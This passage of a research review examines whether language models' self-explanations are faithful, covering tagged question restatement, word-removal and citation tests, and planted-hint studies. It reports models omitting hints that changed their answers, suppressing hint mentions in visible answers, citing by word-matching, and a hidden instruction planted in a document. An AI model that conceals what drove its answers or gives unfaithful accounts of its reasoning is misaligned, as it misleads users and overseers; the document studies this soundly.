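In a larger comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran the two Gemini models five times each on all 17 of the original tasks. Ordinary chain of thought averaged 85.4%, copying the question without tags averaged 85.9%, and HoT averaged 87.2%. The tags therefore seem to add 1.3 points, but scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.0 points for the two prompts that include a copy. HoT's lead over the untagged copy is a little over one standard error for each model and about 1.8 for the two together. The tags are therefore more likely than not to help, but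 the lead falls short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

### Misplaced tags in the examples

To test whether the links between the restated question and the answer matter, Nguyen and colleagues moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases and left the tags in the example questions in place. In one example, the same tag marked "entire shift while humming a tune" in the question and "6 hours yesterday" in the answer. With these examples, four models scored 2.13 points lower than with the normal HoT prompt, but still 1.21 points higher than with ordinary chain of thought.

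The experiment changed only the examples, so it doesn't test whether a model relies on its own tags. The models still wrote their own tags, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models often tagged the right phrases despite the examples. If so, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model's own tags are wrong.

AQUA again accounts for much of the average loss. Accuracy on it fell by 9.93 points, and Nguyen and colleagues think the confusing examples may have led models to leave out tags. They report losses of 0.5 to 0.8 points on three other tasks. They mention seven datasets but name only six, so the average loss without AQUA is 0.8 points if there were seven and 0.6 if there were six. On most tasks, it made little difference whether the examples linked the right phrases.

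Copying the question could also explain the remaining 1.21-point lead over ordinary chain of thought, without any effect from the tags. These prompts still had the model copy the question, and copying alone added 1.7 points in the ablation and 0.5 in the five-run comparison.

### Two measures of hallucination

Nguyen and colleagues also report that HoT reduces hallucination. One of their two measures is SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model checks whether the other answers support each sentence of one answer. Unsupported sentences raise the hallucination score. With HoT, the average score fell from 21.22 to 14.92.

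SelfCheckGPT compares a model's answers with each other, not with the facts, so it rewards consistency. Suppose a passage says that a quarterback's shortest touchdown pass was 7 yards. The method can catch the mistake if the model says 2 yards once and 7 yards every other time, but a model that says 2 yards every time gets a perfect score. An unfaithful explanation would also score perfectly if the model always took the cost of Lena's pens from the answer key and always wrote out the multiplication.

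For the second measure, a newer model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, marked parts of each response as hallucinated. The rates below are the percentages of responses with at least one marked part.

| Task | What the judge looked for | Chain of thought | HoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-GSM (school arithmetic with reordered sentences) | errors in calculation or logic | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic (school arithmetic with new numbers) | errors in calculation or logic | 14.5 | 14.5 |
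| Seven Objects (putting things in order) | errors in calculation or logic | 21.5 | 12.5 |
| SpartQA (positions of shapes) | contradicting or ignoring the question | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Break (reading comprehension) | contradicting or ignoring the question | 14.5 | 14.0 |

On the first three tasks, the judge saw the correct answer. Its instructions were to be "VERY skeptical" about finding errors in a response with the right answer, and to assume that a response with the wrong answer contained at least one error. The hallucination rate on these tasks is therefore largely another measure of accuracy, so a lower rate adds little to the accuracy results.

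On SpartQA and Break, the judge compared the response with the question without seeing the correct answer, which comes closer to measuring whether the response is supported. But the judge found hallucinations in 80% of the ordinary responses on SpartQA, where the Gemini models answered 47% and 62% of the questions correctly. Even if it flagged every wrong answer, more than a quarter of all responses must have been flagged despite having the right answer. Some of those may contain real reasoning errors, but the judge may also have flagged responses that had none.

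It is also unclear which model the judge was assessing. Nguyen and colleagues name Gemini-1.5-Flash, but the accuracy figures they print alongside are Gemini-1.5-Pro's. On R-GSM, for example, they give Pro's rise from 78.18% to 90.91%, whereas Flash rose from 85.91% to 86.36%.

The hallucination rates probably come from Pro as well. Since the judge had to assume an error in every wrong answer, it should have flagged at least as many responses as there were wrong answers. On GSM-Symbolic and Seven Objects, the hallucination rates are at least as high as Pro's error rates but lower than Flash's. On R-GSM, they are lower than both models' error rates. Pro got 22% of the questions wrong with ordinary chain of thought, but the judge flagged only 12% of the responses. Unless the judge saw an easier sample, it missed many errors even though it had the correct answers.

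### Inaccurate copies and the cost of copying

Models don't always copy the question exactly. Llama-3.1-70B changed 231 women and children to 201, which may not have been a random error, because 201 made the passage's total add up.

In another case, an inexact copy may have helped. A reading passage gives a city's population in a jumbled form: "59.38% (52.31% Non-Hispanic) (7.07 White-Hispanic) White". The question is what percentage were not White-Hispanic. With ordinary chain of thought, Gemini-1.5-Pro subtracted the wrong figure from 100 and answered 47.69. With HoT, it subtracted 7.07 and correctly answered 92.93. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a case of highlighting that reduces hallucination. But the HoT copy reads "59.38% White (52.31% Non-Hispanic White) (7.07% White-Hispanic)", which puts the words in a clearer order and adds the missing percent sign. These edits may be why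 the model found the right number. The prompts seem to permit some editing, since the copy in one worked example for AQUA corrects "destiny" to "destination".

Models change long questions much more when they restate them. On a task that involves tracking objects through many swaps, the questions averaged 3,244 tokens and the copies averaged 608, including the tags, so the copies left out more than four-fifths of the text. Any step that depended on the missing text had to draw on the original question. On two other long tasks, the copies were about a fifth shorter than the questions. A reader who looked only at the highlighted copy would not see everything the model had to work with.

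Copying the question also makes responses longer. Across five tasks with long questions, ordinary chain of thought used an average of 427 tokens and HoT used 926, about 2.2 times as many. The 61.8% overhead that Nguyen and colleagues report is the copy's share of the HoT response, not the increase over chain of thought. The increase is proportionally larger when the question is long relative to the reasoning. HoT raised the average from 62 tokens to 469 on one reading task, but from 911 to 1,073 on the swapping task. The prompt is longer too, since each of the eight examples contains its question twice.

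HoT can still take less computation than the alternatives. Self-consistency, in which the model answers a question several times and the most common answer is kept, multiplies the computation by the number of attempts. On the 17 original tasks, chain of thought with self-consistency averaged 86.2%, a point below a single HoT response. Jin and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation by having the model restate only the facts that a step needs. Their training shortened the average response from 969 to 401 tokens for the smaller model and from 1,177 to 677 for the larger.

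### What accuracy can reveal about reliance

A higher score with tagged prompts shows at most that asking for tags changes the model's answers, not that the tagged phrases are the ones the model used. Writing tags might help just by making the model go through the question more slowly, so the tags could improve the answer without accurately showing how the model reached it.

Accuracy is better evidence of faithfulness when the right answer is hard to reach without a particular phrase. One question asks whether a llama could give birth twice during the "War in Vietnam (1945-46)". With ordinary chain of thought, one model recalled the better-known war of 1955 to 1975 and answered yes. With HoT, it referred to the dates in the question and answered no, since a llama gives birth at most once a year. The HoT answer almost certainly depended on the dates. The gain of about 9 points on altered puzzles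 suggests that HoT answers depend on such details fairly often, because a model that answers those puzzles from memory also tends to get them wrong.

The gain on the altered puzzles is the best evidence in the benchmark results that HoT makes models rely more on the question. But the ablation did not include these puzzles, so repeating the unusual phrase, even without tags, might account for the whole gain.

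A correct answer can also come with a poor explanation. Nguyen and colleagues count the model's HoT response to one maths problem as a success. The problem asks for the maximum of an expression but fixes every variable, so the value has to be 0. The response reaches 0 and mentions the fixed values, but most of it is about a general inequality, which the model tries and abandons more than once. The fixed values may well have decided the answer, but a reader would have trouble telling that from the explanation.

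Wrong answers can equally make an explanation seem less faithful than it is, since a model that accurately describes its own mistake gets no credit for the description. A benchmark of altered puzzles could measure reliance more directly by including the familiar version of each puzzle and checking whether the model's answer changes.

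## Tests that remove the words or passages a model cites

If a model used a phrase to reach its answer, removing the phrase should usually change the answer. Tests based on this idea give the closest evidence on whether the parts of a text a model cites are the ones it used. The studies below tested lists of important words, edited sentences and citations of documents, but not HoT. All three resemble tags because the model writes them about its own input.

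### How a removal test works

Suppose a model has to classify the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I left happy."

1. The model reads the review and answers "positive".
2. The experimenter asks which words were most important, and the model lists "superb" and "happy".
3. Software replaces those words in the review with the marker "[REDACTED]".
4. In a fresh session, the model classifies the masked review.

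The list passes only if the model no longer answers "positive" for the review. If the answer stays the same, the model could reach it without the words it listed as important. The test needs a fresh session because the model could otherwise use the missing words and its own previous answer from earlier in the conversation.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) developed this form of the test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* to check chatbots' explanations of their own answers. Earlier erasure tests measured small shifts in the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't reveal, so Madsen and colleagues needed a test that works with the text alone. They told the model that words might be missing and let it answer "unknown". Their prompt also asked for words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined", so the test can directly check whether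 each list fits that description.

Two other kinds of explanation were checked in a similar way. In a redaction, the model rewrites the text with the important words masked. In a counterfactual explanation, it edits the text as little as possible to flip its own answer. A counterfactual passes if the model gives the new answer when it is shown the edited text in a fresh session.

### Results that depend on the model and the task

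Madsen and colleagues tested five models from 2023: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion), and Mistral (7 billion). The four datasets covered film reviews, multiple-choice questions about short stories (bAbI and MCTest), and judging whether one text follows from another (RTE). They counted only the examples that a model had first classified correctly.

No kind of explanation was reliably faithful across models and tasks. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful counterfactuals only on film reviews, and faithful word lists only on bAbI and RTE. The bAbI result is unsurprising because the only words that matter in each story are a person and a place.

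The largest Llama 2 scored about the same whether Madsen and colleagues asked what "you" would answer, what "a human" would answer, or simply what the answer was. They had thought "you" might matter if the model could draw on knowledge of its own behaviour. The similar scores may mean the model was listing the words most people would consider important. They point out that such a list can still pass the test if the model also classifies the text much as people do.

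Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it about whether a model can explain itself, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful list. Still, the failures show that a user who asks in one of these ordinary ways can get an unfaithful explanation.

### Explaining before and after the answer

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT predict a rating between 0 and 1 for each of 100 sentences from film reviews. In one prompt, which is closer to HoT, ChatGPT scored the importance of every word before predicting the rating, while in the other it predicted the rating first.

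| Measure | Explanation first | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 88% |
| Classifications that flip without the top-scored word | 16% | 7% |
| Average fall in the prediction as top-scored words are removed | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Words whose removal leaves the prediction exactly the same | 82.6% | 54.5% |

Explaining first looks better on the flips but worse on the average fall, so the order had no consistent effect on faithfulness. Huang and colleagues also warn that the two prompts in effect create two different models, whose explanations are not strictly comparable. Both orders lowered accuracy from the 92% ChatGPT achieved without explaining.

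The low flip rates are partly a product of the test, since most reviews have no single word that decides the answer. Huang and colleagues also chose words by occlusion, which removes each word in turn and records how far the prediction falls. Removing the top word by that method still flipped only 18% of classifications in the explain-first setup and 14% in the other.

ChatGPT also seems to have guessed what was missing. It gave a score of 0.90 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." Huang and colleagues then removed "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure", one after another. That left "One of the, movies", which ChatGPT still scored at 0.80. A reader would probably fill the gap with "best" too. A strict removal test would count "greatest" as unimportant here, although the model may well have used it when it was present.

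When Huang and colleagues put examples with made-up importance scores in the prompt, ChatGPT tended to copy the scores. If "the" had a score of 0.163 in an example, it was likely to get 0.163 in the new sentence too. They concluded that the model was learning to mimic explanations provided by people instead of reporting its own reasoning. Madsen and colleagues avoided few-shot examples for a related reason, because a proper example would need an explanation known to be true of the model, which no person can supply. The same problem arises when models imitate the tags in HoT's few-shot examples.

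### Training models to name influential words

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, got around the lack of true explanations by measuring which words influenced the model and training it to name them. For an input *x* and the model's answer *ŷ*, they define the influence of a word *w* as

I(*w* | *x*) = p(*ŷ* | *x*) − p(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*)

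where "without *w*" means that "[REDACTED]" takes the word's place. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.55 once "hate" is masked, the influence of "hate" is 0.40 (the probabilities are invented). The word with the highest influence becomes the correct explanation for training.

Doi and colleagues built all three kinds of explanation from the word "hate" in "I hate waking up early". The word list is "hate", the redaction is "I [REDACTED] waking up early", and the counterfactual is "I love waking up early". They got the replacement word by having the model fill the gap with a word that would suit its second most probable answer.

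They fine-tuned two models based on Llama 2, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, for each kind of explanation separately. Each training run used 50,000 constructed explanations, plus 10,000 examples from the models' original training to stop them forgetting other skills. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), deciding how two sentences relate (SNLI), and sorting news articles by topic (AGNews). Doi and colleagues then tested the models on 5,000 new examples, leaving out explanations that broke the format or changed more than one word. The scores are the share of explanations that altered the model's answer when applied to the text:

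| Explanation | Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One important word | Sentiment140 | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| One important word | SNLI | 0.199 | 0.457 | 0.177 | 0.299 |
| One important word | AGNews | 0.248 | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.281 |
| Redaction | Sentiment140 | 0.102 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Redaction | SNLI | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.317 | 0.306 |
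| Redaction | AGNews | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.149 | 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | Sentiment140 | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.303 | 0.595 |
| Counterfactual | SNLI | 0.076 | 0.170 | 0.243 | 0.192 |
| Counterfactual | AGNews | 0.087 | 0.249 | 0.049 | 0.417 |

Fifteen of the 18 scores rose and three fell. The largest fall, from 0.243 to 0.192, was for the 13B model's counterfactuals on SNLI. Training on the tasks alone doesn't explain the gains. When Doi and colleagues trained the models on correct labels without explanations, the one-word scores on Sentiment140 barely changed, ending at 0.126 and 0.141.

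A score of 0.300 is probably close to the maximum. On 1,000 training examples from Sentiment140, masking the most influential word (the one whose masking most lowers the probability of the original answer) changed the answer in only 34.2% of cases for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model. Even a perfect explainer could hardly have done better. Before training, the models reached less than half of that limit.

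When Doi and colleagues let the models list any number of words, the trained models still did better on Sentiment140. The score for word lists rose from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B. These scores don't control for the length of the list, and removing more words is more likely to change the answer.

Doi and colleagues chose the words for training by masking them, and their main test also masked the words the models named. A model could therefore get full credit for learning which words change its answer when "[REDACTED]" replaces them, even if it relies on different words in ordinary text.

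The counterfactual test is less open to this problem because the edited sentences contain no markers. Doi and colleagues report that training on one kind of explanation also improved the others. For example, a model trained only to name words became better at editing sentences to flip its own answer. This suggests that the models learned something broader than how they respond to a marker. But a model can also pass the counterfactual test by writing a clear sentence, without using any information about how it judged the original, since almost any competent classifier would call a sentence like "I love waking up early" positive.

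Another test might rank the same explanations differently. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) scored models' explanations with two measures of faithfulness, one of them from Madsen and colleagues, and found that the two could disagree substantially. They then used the highest-scoring explanations as few-shot examples, across six benchmarks and four models. Accuracy rose slightly on average but fell in some cases, depending on the measure, the task and the model. On classification tasks, explanations by a separate model often worked well as examples, so an explanation can be useful in a prompt without being faithful to the reasoning of the model that reads it.

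### Concepts the explanation leaves out

Removing only the cited words can't reveal an influence that the model failed to cite. Matton therefore changed every important concept in a question, such as a job candidate's age or a patient's symptoms, whether or not the explanation mentioned it. A second model, GPT-4o, rewrote the question with the concept changed or removed, so the new text reads naturally and needs no marker.

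A concept's causal effect is the average KL divergence between the model's answers to the changed question and its answers to the original. Its explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their causal effects and 0 if there is no linear relation.

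In one example, the question was who is more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time. When Matton swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

Matton tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. The brackets give 90% credible intervals:

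| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but individual questions show clear omissions. In one medical case, a patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A list of cited words that included the vital signs could look thorough to a doctor even if it left out her mental status.

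These results are especially relevant to tagged restatement because Matton used a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The explanations normally came before the answer, but they still left out important influences on it.

### Larger models

HoT was tested mostly on large models, so it matters whether results from small ones apply to them. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran the broadest comparison, with 75 models from 13 families. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. In one case, a text described a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the man was outdoors. Adding "greyish" before "building" moved Qwen2.5-72B from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", meaning that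 the text implies he is outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish".

Some earlier tests counted only how often explanations mention inserted words that change an answer. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect score on such a test by repeating the whole input in its explanation. HoT responses do repeat it, so every accurate copy would pass. An experimenter would have to count only tagged words as mentions, and a model could still score well by tagging almost everything.

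Siegel and colleagues measure how often explanations mention inserted words that changed the model's answer and how often they mention inserted words that didn't. If explanations copy the input, both rates are 100%, and the explanations don't show which words mattered. The researchers ask for explanations of different lengths, plot one rate against the other, and use the area under the curve as the score. The score is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones.

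Within each family, larger models scored higher. This may be partly because the tasks called for common sense. Siegel and colleagues note that on such tasks, plausible and faithful explanations probably don't conflict for an accurate model. A larger model might reason more like people do, so the words people expect it to cite are more often the words it used. The trend may not hold where a model conceals its reasoning or relies on a cue that people wouldn't approve of.

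*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend for edits meant to flip the model's answer. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, after accounting for the dataset, model family and prompt. Some of the rise may come from better writing, since larger models are probably better at producing a sentence that clearly deserves the other label.

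Matton's scores show the opposite pattern, with GPT-3.5 ahead of two models that are more advanced. One question suggests that GPT-3.5 scored higher because the facts that all three models often cited had more influence on its answers. The question describes two men helping with a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. All three models' explanations often cited what the men were doing, but that information had an effect of 0.37 on GPT-3.5's answers and 0.03 on each of the other models' answers.

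### Citations of documents

Systems that answer from documents link statements to their sources with numbered citations, which are similar in form to HoT's tags. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites a document because it used the document to produce the statement or because the two share matching words. They studied Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first drafts an answer without citations, then writes a version with them.

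Wallat and colleagues collected a model's answers to real search questions. They took short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of another document, and asked the question again. A phrase without context gives the model nothing to learn from, so they treated a citation of the altered document as a sign that the model was choosing citations by matching words after it had settled on an answer.

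| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document judged relevant but not cited before | 57% |
| Document cited before for something else | 55% |

These figures cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the model made the same statement again. Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but that figure is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower. A relevant document may also have actually influenced the model once it contained the phrase. Still, the 12% for random documents is hard to explain except by word matching. A HoT model that matched words might tag the computed 12 in the recycling answer as fact1, because the question contains "12 cans".

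Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measured reliance without using the model's own citations at all. They split the documents into sentences and create a number of versions, usually 32, each with a random half or so of the sentences removed. For every version, they record the probability *p* that the model would produce the original statement. They then fit a linear formula,

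log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w_d v_d*

where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which suits the data because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested *ContextCite* on bad responses with a known cause, an instruction they had hidden in a document. It ranked the instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. Scoring single words instead of sentences was less accurate, perhaps because words depend on each other more. HoT tags mark phrases of a few words, so the accuracy of scoring them would probably fall between the two.

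Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned removal into a training signal. For a statement *r*, a set of documents *C* and the cited sentences *E*, the reward is

log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The reward is high if the statement is likely given only the cited sentences and unlikely given only the remaining text. If those probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10, the reward is log(0.60 / 0.10), or about 1.8 with natural logarithms.

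Chuang and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised its citation F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations instead raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. For these scores, GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the gains show that rewarding reliance improved support, but they don't measure how faithful the citations became.

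Length was a problem here too, because the highest-reward citations tended to be slightly longer and the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. Without a correction, its average citation grew from 84 tokens to 153, and precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9 to 62.9. Training a model to pass removal tests with its tags could likewise teach it to tag too much.

### Repeated evidence and unnatural text

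Removal tests, like replacement tests, underestimate reliance when the text gives the same information twice. If an uncited sentence repeats the cited one, the statement in the *SelfCite* example might still have a probability of 0.75 after the cited sentence is removed. The reward would then be log(0.60 / 0.75), or about −0.2, even if the model had used the cited sentence. A model that had learned the fact in training could produce the same numbers. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can remove both sentences. If the probability falls sharply, the model depended on the documents, and if it stays high, the model probably learned the fact in training.

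*ContextCite* removes many sentences at once, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect it to struggle with repeated evidence too. Its linear formula gives each sentence a fixed effect, while the effect of a repeated sentence depends on whether its duplicate is present.

Removing words can also produce text unlike anything the model normally reads, so its answer may change just because the input is strange. Madsen and colleagues replaced words with a marker because deleting them could leave ungrammatical sentences. They found that redactions scored about the same as word lists, and took this as a sign that masking caused no trouble, because the model had written the redacted text itself. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model can write text on request that it rarely saw in training.

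Removing whole sentences can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Replacing a phrase with a sensible alternative, as Matton did, avoids most of these problems and stops the model from guessing the original word. It requires more care because the replacement must change one fact without changing the others.

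### Removing phrases that a model has tagged

The people who tagged HoT's examples marked phrases as necessary for answering the question, and Madsen and colleagues had their models make nearly the same claim. Masking the tagged phrases would therefore be a fair test of whether a model's own tags mark necessary phrases, though on ordinary word problems it would again show little about whether the model relied on them.

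The model's copy of the question creates a problem the other studies didn't face. If the experimenter masks "144 cans" in the original but leaves the copy in place, the model can still read the number there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same effect with the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." when the source document gives only the birth year. Their method may find no source for the age, because the model can work it out from its own previous sentence. For HoT, the experimenter should either mask the original and let the model start again, or mask the phrase in both places.

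The failure rates in these studies shouldn't be applied directly to HoT, because many come from small or older models judging sentiment, a task where one word rarely decides the answer and a missing word is easy to guess. The same kinds of failure are more likely to occur with HoT. Models cited words that had little effect and omitted influences that had a large one, and having the model explain before answering didn't reliably prevent either.

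Training could probably make tags more faithful, but the existing methods would need changes. Chuang and colleagues compare several citations for a fixed statement, and Doi and colleagues choose the word to name after the model has answered. In HoT, changing the tags in the question may change the answer, so a trainer would have to generate a new answer for each set of tags and test the tags against that answer.

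## Tests of written reasoning: planted hints and altered steps

Planted-hint tests start with a known influence on the answer, unlike removal tests, which start with the words a model cites. The experimenter adds a cue to the question, finds the cases where it changes the answer, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Saturn, (C) Jupiter or (D) Mars. A model correctly answers C. The experimenter then adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before the question and runs the model again. This time it writes that Saturn is a gas giant that spins very fast, and answers B. The professor's opinion changed the answer, but the model's reasoning doesn't mention the professor.

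The experimenter scores only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer. If the model had stayed with C or moved to D, the experimenter would leave the question out, because nothing would suggest that the model had followed the professor. Each scored response gets 1 if its reasoning mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and the average is the acknowledgement rate.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the planted-hint method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and patterns in the few-shot examples could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

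### Twelve models and six kinds of hint

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Five of the hints were sentences or tags added to the question. Young measured acknowledgement of the hints in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every response. Separately, software searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the responses where it found none.

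| What the hint told the model | Switches to the hinted answer (of 5,976 runs) | Acknowledged, Claude judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
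| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach the answer, while the phrase search counted any text that matched a pattern such as "professor believes". Models therefore seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time but often given other reasons for their answers. A reader would know that the professor had an opinion, but not that it had determined the answer. Tagging the professor's opinion would have the same weakness, since a tag marks a phrase without showing how much it affected the answer.

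Coincidence may partly explain the low rate for the earlier-conversation hint, since a model can switch answers between two runs for other reasons. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches, so coincidences are probably no more common than that. If 186 of the 650 switches for the earlier-conversation hint were coincidences, and none of those responses mentioned the hint, then about 50% of the rest did.

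Acknowledgement rates varied even more between models than between hints. As judged by Claude, they ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported for it, and Young suggests that more explicit hints are one of the reasons. Because an acknowledgement rate depends on both the model and the hints, it cannot be applied to tags as a general failure rate.

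Young also searched for hint-related words in the models' thinking and in their visible answers. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a visible answer is often a summary that omits most of the thinking. Either way, the gap matters for tagged restatement because a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 puts its HoT tags in the visible answer, where hints are mentioned less often.

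### Telling models to report hints

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether different instructions would make models mention hints more often. The December 2025 tests covered 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%). When the prompt told them to look for hints and state whether they would follow them, the rate rose to 100%.

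The 20.7% rate isn't comparable with Young's figures because it covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, although a tag in the question marked another option as verified. The model's explanation didn't mention the tag, which lowers the rate even though the tag hadn't changed the answer.

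Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. In the ordinary condition, 99.4% of responses confirmed it. Mehta concludes that the models had deliberately left the hints out, but this doesn't follow, because the question was still in the conversation and a model could have found the hint when asked. Mehta concedes that the follow-up question may have prompted some of the confirmations.

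When Mehta used the explicit instruction on questions without hints, models still "reported" a hint in 68.2% of trials. That figure may be too high, because the software counted words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have scored "I notice no hints" as a report. The same flaw could have inflated the 100%.

The effect on answers can be measured without counting words. In a separate comparison, models chose the hinted wrong answer in 29.5% of trials with the ordinary prompt and 53.2% with the explicit one, while accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so differences in question difficulty may explain part of the gap. If the prompt caused most of it, asking models to tag every possible influence might make them follow more of the bad ones.

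### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's answer comes from a very large number of parallel calculations, and no short text could report them all. In the planet example, the model may have used both the professor's opinion and what it knew about Saturn. Reasoning that mentions only Saturn would then be accurate but incomplete. The test also checks for only one factor, chosen in advance, so a response that mentions the professor can pass even if the rest of its explanation is false.

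They first reproduced the usual result with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. Depending on the hint and the task, at least 80% of the responses that switched to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. They then checked whether the reasoning in those responses mattered in other ways.

In one check, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In another check, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and tested whether its answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the responses they could test this way contained a step that, once forgotten, changed the answer.

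Their most informative experiment separates two ways in which a hint can work. Let *x* be the question, *x_h* the question with the hint, *c* the reasoning written without the hint and *c_h* the reasoning written with it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*x_h*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c_h*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in an answer's probability when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the new reasoning replaces the old but the hint is left out. Suppose the probability of "Saturn" is 0.05 at first, 0.30 with the hint and the old reasoning, and 0.45 with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

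Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three tasks, and it was sometimes larger than the direct effect. So part of the professor's influence on the answer passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. This is good evidence against the idea that such reasoning has no effect on the answer.

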